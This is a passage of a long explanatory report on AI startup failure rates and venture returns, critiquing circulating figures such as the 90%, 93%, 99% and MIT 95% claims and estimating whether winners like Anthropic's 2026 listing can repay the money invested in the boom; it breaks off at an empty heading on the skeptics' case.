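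Jasper, which sells marketing software that originally relied on OpenAI's models, is still operating. It raised $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT gave people a free way to do much of the same writing. In 2023 Jasper laid off staff and lowered the internal valuation of its shares by 20%. It had raised little compared with its valuation, so if its investors have standard liquidation preferences, a sale for about $150 million would return their money but leave the founders and employees almost nothing.

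These companies all started before ChatGPT's release. Builder.ai was founded in 2016, Humane in 2018 and Jasper in 2021. Journalists write about failures that involve famous investors and a lot of money, while the typical AI company in SimpleClosure's 2025 data had raised $2.4 million and closed with little attention. The well-known cases show how AI startups can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often they do.

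### Cursor and other successes

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, is the largest success among companies that sell applications rather than models. Cursor initially depended on other companies' models, much like the wrappers that dominate SimpleClosure's list. Sierra Ventures reports that Cursor reached $1 billion in revenue in three years.

In April 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP (2026). In June it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, according to *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026), published days after SpaceX's stock-market listing. The purchase took effect on August 14, 2026, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026), although some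 news coverage had described it as complete in June.

Cursor's investors did very well, and those who bought earlier made more. Investors who bought at a $29.3 billion valuation in November 2025 about doubled their money in nine months. Those who invested at $9.9 billion in June 2025 made up to 6x, before dilution, and the seed investors of 2023 made far more. According to The Decoder, they all received SpaceX shares, so their gains are still partly on paper. If the shares fell 40% before an investor could sell, a 6x return would become 3.6x.

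Cognition started in 2023 and bought the remains of Windsurf. In 2026 it was raising money at a $26 billion valuation, according to The Next Web. It is a success on paper, but its investors still need an exit.

Companies that supply computing power have gone public. The chip maker Cerebras raised $5.5 billion when it listed in May 2026, and its shares then jumped 108%, according to a TechCrunch report cited in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, listed in March 2025. Bellomo and Waldock report that its shares had nearly doubled from their first-day closing price by the end of February 2026. Five of the seven recently listed companies in their comparison had fallen by 40% or more, including the design-software company Figma, down 75%. Venture investors usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, so a successful first day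 doesn't guarantee them a good return.

Cerebras and CoreWeave were founded in the 2010s, so their early investors invested well before the current boom. The two companies count toward what the AI boom has paid out, but not toward the success rate of startups that first raised money from 2023 to 2025. Cursor counts toward that rate because it raised its seed round in 2023.

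## Which claims about AI startup failure hold up?

Most of the AI startups funded from 2023 to 2025 have no final outcome yet, but people quote precise failure rates for them. Some of these figures come from real data on other companies or projects, and others have no traceable source.

### Nine in ten, and 93%

The claim that nine out of ten startups fail is older than the AI boom. NanoGlobals' *Is It True That 90% of Startups Fail?* says the claim's exact origin is unclear. The closest source it gives is a 2019 report by the research firm Startup Genome, which found that 1 in 12 entrepreneurs builds a successful business.

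NanoGlobals calls the 90% failure rate accurate but defines it in two ways. It first applies the rate to venture-backed startups, counting those that return less than 10x in ten years as failures. It later applies the rate to startups still looking for a market and uses Ghosh's 75% rate for venture-backed companies.

The claim that 90% of startups fail is true if failure means missing a 10x return. Kerr and colleagues found that only 6% of startups returned more than five times the money invested, so no more than 6% could have returned ten times. The 90% figure is too high as a closure rate. About 65% of new American establishments close within ten years, and 69% of the venture-funded companies that have reached an outcome closed. McLean (2026), in *What AI Is Doing to Startups*, calls the 90% figure "closer to folklore than fact".

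SimpleClosure, a company that handles startup shutdowns, puts the failure rate at 93%. Its 2025 report gives no source for the figure, which also appeared in its report for 2024. The figure can't have come from the company's own records, because startups that stay open never hire SimpleClosure.

The 93% figure is also hard to test because SimpleClosure writes that this share of startups "ultimately" shut down, without giving a time limit. A closure rate depends on the period measured. If 10% of the surviving companies in an industry close each year, 41% will have closed after five years and 93% after 25.

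### Will 99% of AI startups disappear?

One version of the 99% claim began with Robin Li, head of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At a conference in October 2024, he compared AI to the dot-com bubble and said that "probably 1% of the companies will stand out and become huge", according to Asia Financial. He expected a bubble to burst, but Mezha's *Baidu CEO says 99% of AI startups will disappear in the future* (2024) turned his remark into a forecast that the other 99% would disappear. A company can survive, and return its investors' money several times over, without becoming huge.

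"99% of AI Startups Will Be Dead by 2026", an essay that Hedgehog's Srinivas Rao recommends, puts a deadline on the claim. Kanchwala (2025) posted a link to it in a software developers' chat group in June 2025. For 99% of the startups open that month to close by the end of 2026, about 95% of those still open would have had to close each year. In Carta's data, only 10% of startups close within two years of their seed round.

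The forecast that 99% of AI startups would fail was wrong. On November 28, 2026, the startup directory NeuronFeed (2026) listed 1,132 active AI startups founded from 2023 to 2025. If those were the surviving 1%, founders would have had to start about 113,000 AI companies in three years. PitchBook counted only about 17,350 venture deals with AI companies of any age from the start of 2023 to September 2025.

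Roaming Pigs' *Why Most AI Startups Will Fail by 2027* cites unnamed research for a 90% failure rate among AI startups and predicts that more than 80% of current ones will fail by 2027. If failing means closing, about 55% of the remaining startups would have to close each year from January 2026 to reach 80% by the end of 2027, roughly nine times the yearly rate in Carta's data. If failing means losing investors' money, 80% is close to Ghosh's figure for ordinary venture-backed companies, but nobody will know by 2027 whether the prediction was right.

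The Cap Table, a newsletter for startup investors, predicts that 80% of AI startups will "pivot, consolidate, or die in 2026". Hardly any result could disprove this, because successful startups also often change their product or buy a competitor. Forecasters can also postpone a failed prediction. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes people who repeatedly forecast the end of AI progress and choose a later date each time.

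### Did 3,800 AI startups close in 2025?

This count circulates on the blogs of companies that sell AI products. CallSphere's *AI Agent Startup Death-Watch 2026* (2026) reports 3,800 closures in 2025 and another 1,800 in the first quarter of 2026. It divides the total by the 14,000 AI startups it says launched in 2024, and concludes that about 40% failed in under two years.

CallSphere cites SimpleClosure, the job-market tracker TrueUp and the startup database Crunchbase as its sources. McLean gives almost the same figure, 40% of 14,000, but cites CB Insights. The 3,800 figure appears to have no primary source, since no known report from any of the four cited companies contains it. SimpleClosure's 2025 report covered only hundreds of closures of all kinds.

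The 40% figure would be wrong even if both counts were right, because many of the startups that closed had launched before 2024. According to SimpleClosure, most of the pre-seed and seed companies that closed in 2025 were formed in 2021 or 2022, including early AI wrappers.

Other closure counts are much smaller. Carta recorded 966 closures among its American customers in 2024, and AngelList recorded 364, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *2025 Will Likely Be Another Brutal Year of Failed Startups, Data Suggests*. The 3,800 figure is almost three times their sum, even though they cover startups in every industry. Carta's *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* (2024) gives 254 as the highest quarterly total it had recorded that decade. Carta and AngelList count closures only among their own customers, so these comparisons don't disprove the 3,800.

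CallSphere also misstates the peak valuation of Jasper, the marketing-software company, as $125 million. Jasper raised that amount at a valuation of $1.5 billion. CallSphere sells AI voice agents, and its article presents them as a safer choice than the wrappers that closed.

Any count of AI closures depends on what qualifies as an AI startup. NeuronFeed includes only companies whose main product is machine learning, and lists 372 founded in 2024. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google VP Predicts Shakeout* puts the number of AI startups operating worldwide in 2025 at over 90,000. *Nearly 80,000 Chinese AI-related Firms Disappear Since ChatGPT Launch* (Sun, 2024) reports that in China alone, people registered 878,000 "AI-related" businesses between ChatGPT's launch and August 2024, while nearly 80,000 such businesses closed. That definition is loose enough to include many companies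 that no venture investor would consider.

Counts of closures vary just as much. Inc42's *From Burn To Breakdown* (2025) found about 25 closures among Indian startups of all kinds in 2025, mostly through news reports. The data company Tracxn counted 729, according to Jaswal's *729 startups shut in 2025 as regulation, governance reshape India’s tech landscape* (2025).

Lists of discontinued AI products are larger still, but they don't count companies. The website Dang.ai listed 1,895 tools in its "AI Graveyard" by November 20, 2026. 象先志 (2026), in *AI这一年，倒下的APP们*, warns that this total includes tools that merged or changed their names. OpenAI's video app Sora topped the American App Store in September 2025 and shut down seven months later, but OpenAI kept growing.

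### The MIT study and the 95%

In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report for Project NANDA, a group connected with MIT that develops technology for AI agents. The report covers businesses that use AI, such as banks and manufacturers, and does not measure how many AI startups fail.

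Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They distinguished general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from tools built for a specific task. The table shows the share of all organizations that reached each stage.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
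|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organization outside the last cell, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool and so had no pilot that could fail. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20). For chatbots, the success rate was four fifths.

Challapally and colleagues also defined success strictly. Users or executives had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that only paid for itself didn't count. They looked for financial returns six months after the pilot, and acknowledge that this may have been too soon for complex projects.

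Challapally and colleagues misread the chart, as journalists did. In their summary, they write that 95% of organizations are getting "zero return", which ignores the 40% that had successfully implemented chatbots. Elsewhere they call the 95% a failure rate for AI tools. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

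Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organizations. If it was three, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. About ten organizations would have run pilots, so the true success rate among pilots could be from 7% to 65%. Even these ranges assume that the organizations were sampled at random, and they were not.

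Wiblin also points out that the four authors, who were all working on AI agents, had an interest in the conclusion. They argue that business AI fails because it doesn't learn or remember, and they recommend agent technology, including NANDA's own.

Wiblin overstates the case in the other direction when he says that a quarter of custom tools rapidly turn a profit. The researchers counted a productivity gain alone as success, and they relied on interviews, not company accounts. The chart also shows that two thirds of the organizations that investigated a custom tool never piloted it, which is bad news for startups that sell them. One technology chief told the researchers that out of dozens of demonstrations, "Maybe one or two are genuinely useful."

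Challapally and colleagues report that about 67% of tools developed with outside suppliers reached deployment, compared with 33% of those that companies built themselves. But a table in the same report gives almost identical figures as each group's share of all deployments, which is a different measure.

To see the difference, suppose companies try 50 outside tools and deploy 10, and try 100 internal tools and deploy 5. Outside tools make up 67% of the deployments, but their success rate is 20%, compared with 5% for internal tools. The 67% and 33% also can't both be success rates by the standard used in the chart, because the combined rate would then be at least 33%, not 25%. Outside tools probably did better in this sample, but we don't know by how much. Challapally and colleagues add that companies that buy tools may differ from those that build them.

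This is mildly encouraging for AI startups, which are among the outside suppliers. According to Not Ltd's *MIT report*, Challapally said that some young startups were "really excelling" and had gone from no revenue to $20 million in a year.

Defenders of the report can fairly point out that larger surveys also found weak returns. S&P Global surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 and found that 42% of companies had scrapped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% in 2024. The average company dropped 46% of its proofs of concept (Lazzaro, 2025, *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*). In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people, summarized by OIC, 61% of organizations said AI had no effect on company-wide profit.

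Those results show that many companies had trouble turning AI into measurable profit in 2025, when the models were much weaker than they are now. They don't show that the projects were mistakes, because companies run proofs of concept to test ideas cheaply and stop if the results are bad.

Articles about startups still cite two figures about corporate projects, neither of which can serve as a base rate for startups. McLean repeats the 95% in a discussion of startup failure. Сизов (2026), in *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується*, cites S&P's 42% alongside the closures of AI companies and describes it as a share of projects, though it is a share of companies.

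### Four faulty inferences

Even an accurate failure rate can lead to a wrong conclusion.

A high failure rate among AI startups would not show that AI is a bubble, because most venture-backed startups lose money for their investors in ordinary years too. Suppose investors put $100 billion into each of two industries, and 75% of the startups in each fail. If the winners return $250 billion in one industry and $40 billion in the other, investors overpaid only in the second. Judging whether AI is a bubble requires comparing it with earlier technology booms, including the prices investors paid.

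Others argue that failure is normal, so nothing can be learned from losses. CallSphere describes the 40% failure rate it reports as the market "doing its job". It could have called a low rate healthy too, so no result could refute this claim. Deciding beforehand what rate would be surprising makes the claim testable. By Carta's figures, about 22 of 100 startups should close within four years of their seed round. If the closures are independent, chance alone will rarely take that number below 14 or above 30. If 45 close, something is wrong with the companies or their market.

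Even if one AI company is certain to become enormous, a stake in any particular AI startup may be a bad investment. Suppose one of 1,000 startups becomes worth $50 billion and the rest become worthless. Their average value is $50 million, so buying 1% of every company at a valuation of $20 million would return 2.5 times the investment. At a valuation of $100 million, it would lose half the money. An investor who bought only one stake at random would have a 99.9% chance of losing everything at either valuation.

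The leading AI companies of early 2024 show the same problem. S&P Global (2026) revisited a list of 14 front-runners in generative AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic already led. Two years later, those two were raising money at valuations in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while three of the ten best-funded had declined severely. An investor who correctly predicted enormous winners could still have invested in one of those three.

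Investors also defend a high price by pointing out that past winners looked overpriced at the time. This is survivorship bias, which means judging a group only by its survivors. Suppose 100 startups looked overpriced, and five of them returned 10x while the other 95 returned 0.3x. All five winners looked overpriced, but an investor who put equal amounts into all 100 would have got back only 0.79x. Investors who argue this way leave out companies such as the more than 220 former unicorns that PitchBook now values below $1 billion.

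### Do startups built on others' models fail more often?

There are good reasons to expect simple wrappers to fail. Fortune (2026) describes them as under pressure from both the companies that own the platforms and falling prices. For example, startups could charge for AI search while general chatbots couldn't search the web, but by February 2025 ChatGPT offered search to all its users. The AI search engine Phind announced in January 2026 that it would close, a month after raising money.

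The usual evidence that wrappers fail more often than other AI startups is that wrappers and other applications dominate the AI closures SimpleClosure handled, but they may also dominate AI startups in general. TechBehemoths' *Why Most AI Startups Fail?* cites a survey in which 73% of 200 funded AI startups used other companies' models. If every startup had the same risk of closing, startups using other companies' models would make up about 73% of closures.

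A fair comparison needs both shares:

relative closure rate = (wrappers' share of closures ÷ wrappers' share of startups) ÷ (others' share of closures ÷ others' share of startups)

If wrappers were 73% of startups and 85% of closures, they would close about 2.1 times as often as other startups. SimpleClosure doesn't publish the shares needed for this calculation. Its categories don't quite fit the question either, because many of the infrastructure companies it compares with wrappers also depend on other companies' models.

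Better evidence would come from cohort data, which follow startups that began in the same year and raised similar amounts. Researchers would have to classify each startup at the beginning, because a wrapper that succeeds can later afford to train its own models. Cursor, for example, first relied on other companies' models. If researchers classified startups by what they do now, such successes would leave the wrapper group, and wrappers would look riskier than they were.

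S&P Global's list of front-runners covers 14 companies chosen in advance. Most of them developed their own models, so owning a model doesn't guarantee success. But the list is too short and includes too few wrappers to compare them with model developers.

The claim that wrappers close more often is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is true, investors may lose more on each infrastructure company that closes, because the infrastructure companies in SimpleClosure's data had raised about twice as much as the wrappers.

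### How to use a base rate

Suppose an investor is considering an AI startup that raised its seed round two years ago, and wants to estimate its chance of failing.

The investor should start by defining failure, because whether a company failed can depend on the measure. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026), but its investors had already received about 2.5 times the price of the last round from its 2024 deal with Google. A count of bankruptcies would therefore include it as a failure, while a loss ratio would treat it as a success.

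Here, failure means closing within the next two years. If it instead means that investors get back less than they invested, the starting estimate of the failure rate is between a half and three quarters, depending on which earlier study the investor uses.

Carta's seed-funded startups are a good reference class for AI startups. New establishments in the information sector are a weaker one, since most never raised venture money, but comparing the two groups shows how much the choice matters.

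The investor then has to match ages, because this startup has already survived two years. In Carta's data, 90 of every 100 startups are still open two years after their seed round, and 78 after four:

chance of closing in the next two years = 1 − 78 ÷ 90 = 13%

The same calculation for the information sector gives 22% (1 − 49.5 ÷ 63.5). The investor could reasonably start with 13% and use 22% as a pessimistic alternative.

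The last step is to adjust for evidence about the company itself. Bayes' rule does this with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is among startups that close ÷ how common it is among startups that survive)

Suppose the startup's model supplier has just released a competing product, and the investor judges that this happens twice as often to startups that close as to those that don't. The odds of closing double, so the chance of closing rises from 13% to about 24%, or from 22% to about 36%.

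The ratio is usually a judgment, and people can easily count the same evidence twice. If the new competitor has caused the startup's sales to fall, the competitor and the falling sales are not independent pieces of bad news. Some evidence should hardly change the estimate. For example, an impressive demonstration may be almost as common among startups that close as among those that survive, in which case the ratio is close to 1.

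## At the prices paid, can a few large winners pay for the AI boom?

An investor can correctly estimate an AI startup's chance of failing and still lose money by paying too much for it. Investors in the boom as a whole can lose money the same way, because the winners have to earn back both the money lost on the failures and the high prices investors paid for the winners.

The largest winner to list so far is Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Six of its shareholders together own stakes worth more than half of all the money invested in American AI startups since the start of 2023, but Amazon and Google hold most of that value. Investors put in nearly half of that money during the first six months of 2026, at much higher prices than before.

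### Where the money went

AI's share of the money invested in American startups doubled in about three years, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026).

| Period | AI startups | Other startups | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71B | $96B | 42% |
| 2024 | $116B | $99B | 54% |
| 2025 | $209B | $110B | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $356B | $57B | 86% |

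Funding for non-AI startups grew slightly over these years but is still less than half of the $237 billion they raised in 2021. AI's share of deals stayed at about 43% from 2025 to the first half of 2026, so its share of the money jumped because AI rounds got bigger.

Three rounds account for much of the increase. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. The two companies took 53% of all venture money invested in the half-year, and other AI companies took 71% of the rest.

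Megadeals, meaning rounds of $100 million or more, took 87.5% of the money. Smaller deals raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, so their yearly pace has barely changed. Their share fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% because megadeals grew so much.

AI's share of venture investment fell after June. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested through September. If the earlier figures have not been revised, AI's share in the third quarter alone was about 69%.

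Headline amounts can also overstate the new money. Investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before it was announced.

### What an AI startup costs

Investors pay more for AI companies than for others at every stage. The table compares median pre-money valuations in the first half of 2026, using figures from Stanford and colleagues.

| Stage | AI companies | Other companies | Ratio |
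|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83M | $44M | 1.9 |
| Series B | $267M | $134M | 2.0 |
| Series C | $648M | $398M | 1.6 |
| Series D and later | $4,250M | $644M | 6.6 |

AI companies may deserve a higher price if they grow faster, but a higher price also means a company must become larger to give its investors the same return. To return 10x to its new investors, the median AI company must be worth at least $830 million if they invest at Series A, and at least $42.5 billion if they invest at Series D or later. Dilution and the new money in the round raise both figures. As noted earlier, Nada counted only 27 American exits above $10 billion in the ten years to 2025.

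The valuation gap between AI companies and others has widened quickly at the latest stages. The median AI valuation at Series D and later was roughly three times that of other companies, according to PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025).

### How the entry price limits the multiple

An investor's multiple depends on three numbers:

multiple = (company's value at exit ÷ post-money valuation at entry) × share of the stake left after dilution

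Investors bought Anthropic shares at very different valuations within about 15 months, which shows how much the entry price matters. The company priced its IPO at $83 per share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That value is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Some reports use a smaller share count and arrive at about $1.1 trillion.

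| Time of investment | Valuation at entry | Multiple at the $83 price, before dilution | Company value needed for 10x, before dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5B | 24x | $615B |
| Later in 2025 | $183B | 8.2x | $1.8T |
| First quarter of 2026 | $380B | 3.9x | $3.8T |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $965B | 1.6x | $9.7T |

Notable Capital, which mostly backs young companies, invested in Anthropic in March 2025. It put in about 10% of the American part of a fund of more than $1 billion, although several of its limited partners had doubts, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). Its paper return is about 15x, lower than the table's 24x, probably mostly because Anthropic kept issuing shares to raise money, which diluted Notable's stake. Even at 15x, the investment is worth 1.5 times the whole American part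 of the fund.

GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, bought later, putting more than $4.5 billion into the three rounds at valuations of $183 billion, $380 billion and $965 billion. It owned about 1% of Anthropic after the listing, a stake worth around $15 billion at the $83 price, or about 3.3 times what it invested. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same 15x return for GIC as for Notable, but GIC's entry prices were too high for that.

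PitchBook modeled how returns depend on the stage at which investors buy. Early deals carried more risk and more upside. At Series D and later, outcomes clustered around the median, and a high return required an extremely valuable exit.

Late investors therefore can't afford many failures. Suppose a seed investor wants a 3x return overall and 60% of the money goes into companies that return nothing. The other 40% must return 7.5x, so a company bought at a $20 million valuation has to reach $150 million, ignoring dilution. If a late-stage investor wants the same 3x and loses only 30% of the money, the other 70% must return 4.3x, so a company bought at $965 billion would have to reach $4.1 trillion.

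### Startups that began with $100 million

Some AI startups now raise their first funding round at high prices. Bison Ventures, a venture firm, looked for every publicly known first round of at least $100 million in the past 15 years and found about 200. Roughly 1% of them returned 10x or more to the first investors, according to Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Seeds Rarely Deliver Venture Returns, Data Shows*.

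That 1% figure is not final, because only 20% of the companies had exited. It represents two of the 200 companies, or 5% of the roughly 40 that had exited. In the study's forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic would double the number of very large returns once they exited, raising the overall rate to about 2%. Kerr and colleagues found that 6% of ordinary venture-backed startups returned more than 5x, so the share that returned 10x was smaller. The Bison figures don't clearly show that large first rounds lead to big winners less often, but they give no sign that the extra money makes big winners more common.

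A high starting price limits the best outcomes. OpenAI's first-round investors expect to make 30x to 40x their money, although investors valued the company at $852 billion in its latest round. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each made more than 300x on Google, and First Round Capital made nearly 5,000x on Uber, turning about $500,000 into $2.5 billion. A large fund might still prefer OpenAI's multiple, since 30x on $1 billion earns far more money than 5,000x on $500,000.

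Pipeline Road also notes that many leading AI companies started small. Cursor raised less than $10 million in its first round, the voice company ElevenLabs $2 million and the model developer Cohere $5 million, and each is now worth more than $5 billion. This is weak evidence that small first rounds work better. Almost every startup begins with one, and Stanford and colleagues estimate that 5,674 American startups raised their first venture money in the first half of 2026. Most winners would therefore have started small even if large first rounds worked better.

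### How much do the winners have to return?

Investors put $356 billion into American AI startups in the first half of 2026. To triple that money, they need to get back $1.07 trillion. The companies would have to be worth several times that amount, since these investors own only a small part of each one.

| Where the money went | Invested | Needed for 3x | Company value this requires, before further dilution |
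|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122B | $366B | $2.6T |
| Anthropic | $95B | $285B | $2.9T for the later round |
| All other AI startups | $139B | $417B | $2.8T, if investors bought 15% on average |
| Total | $356B | $1,068B | $8.3T |

The 15% share is an assumption, and the third row depends heavily on it. If investors bought 25% of these companies, they would need to be worth only $1.7 trillion.

Past exits were much smaller. In Nada's table, American exits above $100 million totaled about $1.8 trillion from 2016 to 2025. Stanford and colleagues also count smaller exits, and their yearly totals add up to $2.6 trillion. Investors owned only part of those companies. If they owned half, they received between $0.9 trillion and $1.3 trillion from ten years of exits, about as much as they now need from six months of AI investments.

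A 3x target may be too high for the largest rounds. Late-stage investors told Gompers and colleagues they required 3.2x, but OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger and better established than most late-stage startups. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in the *Venture Monitor* that investing in a few leading AI companies "increasingly resembles private infrastructure finance", where investors normally aim for lower returns. Investors satisfied with 15% a year would need about 2x after five years, or $712 billion in total.

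Future exits could also be larger than past ones. Anthropic alone listed at a value not far below Nada's total for the whole decade. Investors put $95 billion into Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and their shares were worth about $195 billion at the listing price, or 2.1 times what they invested. This estimate accounts for dilution only from the new shares issued in its second-quarter round and at its listing.

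The share price has swung widely since then. It fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It was $119.68 by December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The same $95 billion investment was therefore worth 1.8x at the low and about 3x less than two weeks later. The 3x is an average across two rounds. Investors who bought at $380 billion had about 5x on paper, while those who bought at $965 billion had about 2x.

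OpenAI and the smaller companies are still much further from justifying the prices investors paid. The $139 billion in the third row is the hardest part to judge because it is spread over thousands of companies, most of which will probably lose money for their investors.

It looks much easier for a few large winners to pay for the boom if the calculation includes the earlier years, when investors paid less. Investors put $751 billion into American AI startups from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. Just after Anthropic's listing, Amazon's and Google's stakes in the company were together worth about $316 billion, and the investment firm Iconiq's was worth more than $26 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion, and Bessemer held about $10 billion, according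 to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

These six stakes add up to about $400 billion, or about $570 billion at the price on December 3. A few winners could therefore plausibly repay everything invested in American AI startups since 2023. Returning three times that investment would take $2.25 trillion. These sums exclude large technology companies' spending on their own data centers, which the startups' shares were never meant to repay.

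### What the winners have paid so far

Anthropic's listing raised a record amount of money, but almost none of it went to venture investors. The offering sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion, and its seven founders, who each sold about $280 million of stock, received the remaining $2 billion or so. Until venture firms sell their shares or distribute them to their limited partners, their gains raise a fund's TVPI but not its DPI.

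At least four venture firms were in line to make 10 times their money or more on Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. But in an April 2024 memo, Bessemer's investors had warned that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets.

Public investors have done worse. Many hedge funds that missed the offering paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, and the price closed at $88.91 the next day. Holding shares after a listing is generally risky. Stanford and colleagues found that, of ten of the largest American technology listings, only three saw their shares rise in the first year. The chip maker Cerebras had a strong first day, but its shares had fallen below the offer price by the summer.

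OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing by mid-2026. PitchBook's model gave it an 89% chance of listing within a year and valued it at $905 billion, only 6% above the price investors paid in the first quarter.

xAI's investors got their exit through a merger. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in the first quarter of 2026 in a deal worth $250 billion, then listed its own shares at a value of $1.7 trillion. The merger turned xAI shares into SpaceX shares, so what xAI's investors earn now depends partly on rockets and satellites.

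The merger also inflates the exit totals. Stanford and colleagues count $2.19 trillion of exits in the first half of 2026, including both the $250 billion merger and the $1.7 trillion listing. SpaceX already included xAI when it listed, so this total counts xAI twice. Their claim that SpaceX's listing was worth more than all exits of the past decade combined is also wrong, because their yearly figures for 2016 to 2025 add up to $2.6 trillion.

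### Most funds have not shared in it

The typical venture fund has returned little cash to its investors during the boom. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) cites PitchBook's finding that the median fund in every vintage from the past decade has paid limited partners less than they put in. The median yearly return for North American funds that began since 2019 is below 10%, even counting unrealized gains. At 8% a year, money grows only 1.36x in four years.

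Funds that began in 2021 and 2022 did much of their buying when prices for ordinary software companies were at or near their peak. Those that began in 2023 and 2024 could buy AI companies earlier in the boom. The 2023 funds had large paper gains in 2025, but young funds have had little time to sell anything.

Many paper valuations are also out of date. At the end of 2025, 41% of American unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Investors sell each other shares in private companies that last raised money in 2021 for 59.1% less than the last valuation, according to Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026).

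Suppose a fund's limited partners have paid in $100 million and received $10 million, and the fund values its remaining holdings at $130 million. Its TVPI is 1.4x and its DPI is 0.1x. If $50 million of those holdings are companies still valued at their 2021 prices, selling them at a discount of about 60% would bring in about $20 million and lower the fund's TVPI to 1.1x. Some funds have already lowered their estimates, so their loss would be smaller.

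American unicorns were worth $5.3 trillion on paper in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic made up about a third of that. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, but none owns more than 5%, and most venture funds own none of it. Stanford and colleagues expect "a large portion of investors" to receive nothing from the listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of the money in the biggest rounds didn't come from venture funds. American venture funds raised $75 billion from their limited partners in 2025, while startups raised $319 billion. The rest came from sources including large companies, sovereign funds, asset managers and money that venture funds had raised earlier. In the first half of 2026, corporate investors took part in only 21% of deals, but those deals accounted for 83% of the money. The boom could therefore pay off well for Amazon and Google and still disappoint a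 pension fund that invests through ordinary venture funds.

Limited partners have responded by giving more of their money to well-known firms. Three of them, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital, received 48% of the money committed to venture funds in the first half of 2026, according to *Venture Capital Has Never Been This Concentrated* (Silverio, 2026).

### The optimists' case

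The best evidence for the optimists is that AI companies' sales are growing faster than their costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from 68 cents a year earlier. Its revenue had gone from less than its computing costs to more than them, leaving some money for staff and other expenses. If that trend continues, growth will bring in more money than it uses.

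Demand for AI is already large, with business spending at $177 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $437.4B Commitments, Enterprise AI Spend Hits $177B, Sequoia Closes London Office* (Dominguez, 2026). People also adopted AI unusually quickly, which is one reason Correlation Ventures expects high returns.

Optimists also expect the AI market to be larger than the software market. Companies have traditionally bought software to help their employees work faster, so a software budget is usually much smaller than a payroll. Stanford, the PitchBook analyst, notes that AI products "can, in some cases, replace hiring". If they do so widely, AI companies can compete for the money businesses now spend on wages. Chambless attributes part of the investment in AI to an industry consensus about "the wholesale impact of AI technology".

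Stanford writes that investment should focus on companies using AI if the technology "creates the next wave of industrial innovation." Some investors expect more large exits soon. Somesh Dash, a partner at the venture firm IVP, hopes that at least six AI companies will go public in late 2027 at valuations above $10 billion each.

### The skeptics' case

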